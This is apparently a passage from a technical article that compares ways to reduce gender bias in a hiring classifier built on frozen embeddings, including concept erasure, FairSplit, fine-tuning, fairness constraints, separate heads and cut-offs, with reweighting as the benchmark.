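LEACE reverses the bias because, to give men and women the same average score, the head has to subtract 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first. This lowers every man's score because most men in the data are surgeons. Equalising the averages separately among surgeons and among nurses avoids this, because within each occupation the averages for men and women differ only in the second coordinate.

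He and colleagues prove that the conflict is general. Suppose a head's average score is m_S for surgeons and m_N for nurses, and that within each occupation it is the same for men and women. The average man's score then exceeds the average woman's by

(0.9 − 0.1)(m_S − m_N)

This is zero only if surgeons and nurses also have the same average score, and then the head has lost its linear signal about occupation. The company must therefore choose between hiding gender overall and hiding it within each occupation. Hiding it within each occupation is more useful for equalizing true positive rates. Ravfogel and colleagues used a version of this approach in their fairness experiments, training each round's gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen occupation.

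He and colleagues tested LEACE on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes with four image encoders. With all four encoders, the sensitive attribute was still detectable after erasure among images with the same label. They also studied chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. Their own method equalises the averages within each diagnosis, and it recovered most of the diagnostic performance that LEACE had lost.

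These results also show that auditing LEACE on the data used to fit it can mislead. A fully trained linear probe for gender has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on that data by construction, so passing this test is no evidence that the erasure will work on new biographies or within an occupation.

Erasure can't fix a weaker label signal for women, because no calculation from a frozen embedding can add information about their jobs that the embedding lacks. In the earlier example, men and women both average zero on the embedding's only coordinate, so LEACE changes nothing, and the head still identifies 93.3 percent of male surgeons and 69.1 percent of female surgeons. Erasing within occupations would delete that coordinate and make the predictions equally useless for men and women.

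When the label signal differs by gender, erasing gender within each occupation leaves the head using the sum of the men's and women's coordinates. The head then finds 85.6 percent of surgeons of each gender, the same as with equal weights, but does worse than separate heads for men and women.

Empirical comparisons don't favour erasure either. On frozen BERT embeddings, nullspace projection closed much less of the gap than reweighting did. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 models to compare methods that try to hide or separate out sensitive information during training (*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, 2021). They found that the information remained in the representations, and they attribute the reductions in bias to loss functions that balance the subgroups.

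### Choosing which coordinates the head can see

A recent method tries to sort the information instead of deleting it. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, divide an embedding into a "Fair Space", which the head uses, and a "Sensitive Space", which it never sees. For each coordinate j, they calculate

b_j = V_group / (V_label + V_group)

V_label is how much the coordinate varies among people with the same label, and V_group is how much it varies among people in the same group. The coordinate goes into the Fair Space if b_j is above 0.5, which means it follows the label more closely than the group. Training also penalizes statistical dependence between the Fair Space and the group, and rewards dependence between the Sensitive Space and the group. Unlike LEACE, the penalty can detect nonlinear dependence.

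One test used CelebA's "attractive" label, which annotators gave to women far more often than to men. FairSplit cut the demographic parity gap from 52.8 to 18.3 points and the true positive rate gap from 36.8 to 2.6. Average precision, which summarises precision across all cut-offs, fell from 84.5 to 80.4 percent. Applying the dependence penalty to the whole embedding, with no Sensitive Space, left a demographic parity gap of 26.6 points, so the split contributed to the reduction.

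Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable because the share of positive labels in that dataset differs by 40 points between men and women. A known theorem implies that with a parity gap of 18.3 points, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 21.7 percent. On census records, where the share of positive labels differed by 19.8 points, FairSplit reduced the parity gap from 19.4 to 1.0 points and left the true positive rate gap roughly unchanged at 8.2 points. Two other methods reached similar parity but widened the true positive rate gap to more than 32 points.

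The most relevant test for the hiring company used frozen encoders. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a small layer on top of each encoder and learned the Fair Space while predicting high cheekbones. They then fitted a new linear head to the same Fair Space to predict age, without gender labels. They compared the results with those of the same architecture trained without the split.

| Frozen encoder | Demographic parity gap, before / after | True positive rate gap, before / after |
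|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 21.4 / 9.1 | 4.9 / 0.8 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 23.4 / 12.2 | 6.1 / 0.9 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 23.5 / 9.1 | 7.3 / 0.5 |

Average precision stayed within 5 percent of its original value. Sample weights correct only the head they were used to train, so a company that expects to train many heads on the same embeddings has a reason to consider such a split. However, a nonlinear probe could still recover the sensitive attribute from the Fair Space.

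But the main comparisons don't include reweighting, so they can't show whether FairSplit beats it on a single task. FairSplit is also sensitive to missing or incorrect group labels. The CelebA parity gap rose to 28.0 points when 30 percent of the labels were missing, and the benefit disappeared when 30 percent were incorrect.

### Changing the encoder through fine-tuning

If the company could update its encoder, it could choose fine-tuning data to counteract the encoder's bias. Wang and Russakovsky tested this with photographs in which women made up 20 percent of the people with bags under their eyes. They fine-tuned every layer of a pretrained network on 1,024 images and compared collecting new images with reweighting the existing ones. The gap here is the difference in false positive rates between women and men.

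| Women's share of people with eye bags | New images: AUC / gap | Reweighted images: AUC / gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (unchanged) | 0.88 / 46 points | 0.89 / 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 / 27 points | 0.89 / 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 / 5 points | 0.86 / 17 points |

Reweighting achieved about two thirds of the reduction that new images did, without collecting more data. New images probably did better because they add different examples of the rare combination, while reweighting gives more influence to the few already in the training set.

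They found that modest changes to the fine-tuning data could also compensate when the pretraining data had left out part of a category. A network pretrained on ImageNet, whose photographs come mostly from richer countries, initially recognised household objects from around the world less accurately than one pretrained on a more diverse collection (8.4 versus 13.1 percent). Only 10 percent of the ImageNet network's 128 fine-tuning images came from the more diverse test collection. Raising that to 20 percent increased its accuracy to 21.7 percent.

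Results for text are less encouraging. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tried to reduce gender bias in RoBERTa by subtracting gender-related directions from its word embeddings, then fine-tuned it on the occupation biographies with pronouns removed. The subtraction made the model associate occupations less strongly with "he" or "she", but had little effect on the fine-tuned classifier. Its chance of recognising a surgeon was still about 1.3 times as high for men as for women, however strong the correction was.

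The gaps followed the fine-tuning data much more closely. Across occupations, a 10 percent increase in the prevalence of women's biographies was associated with a 6.5 percent increase in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. Yet balancing the biographies barely changed the gaps in the pretrained model, so the gender mix may be a proxy for something else, such as differences in how men and women describe their work. Steed and colleagues similarly note that resampling doesn't alter the contexts in which words appear.

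These results don't carry over directly to a frozen encoder. Fine-tuning can rebuild a feature that was removed from the input layer because it can change every later layer, but a head on a frozen encoder can't recover a direction that the company has erased from the final embedding. Steed and colleagues' negative result is therefore weak evidence against concept erasure in the hiring tool. Wang and Russakovsky's success with better training data may also have depended on retraining the encoder.

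### Constraining the head

The company can leave the embedding alone and penalise the head directly for treating groups differently. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, minimise

classification loss + α(false positive gap + false negative gap)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. They calculate the gaps from predicted probabilities, which change smoothly as the coefficients change.

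Applying the penalty to a whole network failed on CelebA hair colour because the network fitted its training images perfectly. The equalised odds gap (the larger of the true and false positive rate gaps) was zero on the training images but 49.9 points on test images. When Mao and colleagues constrained only the last layer, the gap on test images was 15.3 points.

They also fitted heads to an encoder trained only on ImageNet, which is close to the hiring company's situation. "Balanced data" means data with equal numbers from each cell, balanced by sampling rather than by weighting the loss.

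| Head on a fixed ImageNet encoder | CelebA hair colour: accuracy / gap | UTKFace age: accuracy / gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.1% / 41.2 | 69.5% / 18.5 |
| Constraint | 86.7% / 30.2 | 68.7% / 19.7 |
| Balanced data | 85.6% / 11.4 | 70.2% / 12.7 |
| Both | 84.1% / 6.2 | 68.2% / 3.3 |

Balancing did much better than the constraint alone, and the two together did best. Balancing had some advantage in this comparison because the balanced CelebA sample contained 1,569 blond men, while the validation set used for the other two heads had only 182.

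The formula for the constraint may also explain why it works better on balanced data. As printed, it divides each group's false positives by the size of the whole group instead of by the number of people in it whose true label is negative. In the hiring data, nurses are the negative class, and they make up 10 percent of men and 90 percent of women. A head that mislabelled 6.7 percent of the nurses of each gender would satisfy equalised odds on false positives, but the formula would give 0.7 percent for men and 6 percent for women, and the constraint would push the head away from equal false positive rates. This distortion disappears when the cells are equal in size.

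*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) tested penalties on embeddings from Google's large language model PaLM 2. Its toxic-comment detector, a logistic regression on the last-layer embeddings, flagged harmless comments mentioning Muslims 2.24 times as often as those mentioning Christians, and those mentioning Jews 1.71 times as often. Asking PaLM 2 directly whether a comment was toxic gave lower ratios, 1.89 and 1.48, but was less accurate overall.

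Their penalty compares the full distribution of scores for harmless comments about each group, instead of only the average. It reduced the gaps without much loss of accuracy. A separate correction model, which adjusts the scores after training, generally gave a worse trade-off. However, a company can use it with access only to a classifier's scores, and it still helped when applied to a larger version of PaLM 2. Asking the model to be fair had limited effect. The study doesn't compare any of these methods with reweighting.

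### Separate heads and cut-offs

If the company knows each applicant's gender, it can set different cut-offs for men and women without retraining the model. In the spurious-feature example, raising the cut-off on the score by 2.197 for men and lowering it by 2.197 for women has the same effect as joint balancing. Hardt and colleagues propose using held-out data to choose cut-offs that give the groups equal true positive rates.

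Equalised odds can also require random decisions. In the weaker-signal example, the women's true and false positive rates are 69.1 and 30.9 percent. The company could give men the same rates by following the head's decision for 44 percent of them and tossing a coin for the other 56 percent, but this would not identify any more female surgeons.

Separate heads can do more when the label signal is group-specific, as the earlier calculation showed. But they don't remove a spurious feature, because each head learns its own group's base rate. Since most men in the training data are surgeons and most women are nurses, the two heads reproduce the original bias unless the company also balances occupations within each gender.

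Both remedies use an applicant's gender at decision time, which may be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A biography classifier might count as such a test, and the company would be unwise to assume otherwise without legal advice. The company also may not know an applicant's gender when a biography arrives.

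A reweighted head that doesn't receive gender as an input avoids the most direct form of this problem, since the company uses gender only in training. If the head does receive gender, reweighting amounts to setting a different cut-off for each group.

### Where reweighting won

The clearest direct comparison uses simulated brain scans. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023) generated 2,002 images by deforming a template brain. One deformation represented a disease, and a second, unrelated deformation marked a group. They gave the group marker to 70 percent of the diseased brains and 30 percent of the healthy ones, so a network could use it as a shortcut for predicting disease.

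They compared joint-balancing weights with separate models for each group and with "bias unlearning". Unlearning first trains a network to detect the disease, then trains a second head to recognise the group. Finally, it adjusts the network until the second head does no better than chance, while trying to preserve the network's ability to detect the disease. The table gives results for the version where the two deformations were next to each other.

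| | Disease found, with / without marker | False alarms, with / without marker |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93.9% / 73.5% | 26.8% / 7.8% |
| Reweighting | 84.3% / 84.7% | 14.4% / 16.3% |
| Unlearning | 92.7% / 81.5% | 26.8% / 12.4% |
| Separate models | 92.7% / 72.1% | 24.1% / 6.9% |

Reweighting almost eliminated both gaps, although overall accuracy fell from 87.7 to 84.3 percent on test images with the same skew. Unlearning prevented the second head from identifying the group but left much of the gap. Unlearning worked better when the marker was on the other side of the brain, perhaps because the network could separate the two deformations more easily.

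Stanley and colleagues report near-zero gaps for the separate models, but they measure these gaps relative to separate models trained on images with no marker. Those baseline models already had a gap of 22.9 points in the share of disease found, because one group contained mostly diseased brains and the other mostly healthy ones. The actual gap for the models trained with the marker was about as large as with no repair, as expected from models that learn different base rates.

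This setup was favourable to reweighting. The researchers controlled the only spurious feature, labelled it perfectly and made the disease look similar in both groups. They also trained the whole network, so the sample weights could change its features.

A newer study, *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It keeps a trained network's parameters fixed and learns which neurons to switch off. On handwritten digits whose background colour matched the digit 99 percent of the time, the original network was 88.9 percent accurate on unbiased test images. Switching off neurons without any correction for bias raised this to 91.9 percent, and adding cell weights to the loss raised it to 96.0. An extra penalty on information about the colour raised it only to 96.1, and the penalty without the weights gave 91.1. Most of the improvement therefore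 came from the weights, even in a method meant to find an unbiased part of the network.

Reweighting isn't always the best way to use group information. For frozen image encoders, using cluster shares to set margins worked better than using them to set weights, and Mao and colleagues' results suggest combining balanced data with a constraint. The table compares the main options for the hiring company.

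| Repair | Data needed | Bias addressed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the head | Gender labels in training | Spurious features; a compromise for group-specific signals | Fewer correct results for some groups; weights can fade when the head fits every example |
| Concept erasure | Gender labels to fit the eraser, and occupation labels to erase within occupations | Spurious features | Can delete the label signal or reverse the bias |
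| FairSplit | Accurate gender labels in training | Spurious features, across several related tasks | Lower precision when base rates differ |
| Fine-tuning the encoder | Access to the network and well-chosen examples | All three kinds, if the biographies contain the missing information | Data collection and computing |
| Constraint on the head | Gender labels in training | Spurious features | Lower accuracy and another setting to tune |
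| Separate heads | Gender labels in training and use, with enough examples of each gender | Group-specific signals | Less data per head; legal risk |
| Group-specific cut-offs | Gender labels on held-out data and in use | Spurious features that shift a group's scores | Legal risk; a weaker signal still means worse errors for someone |
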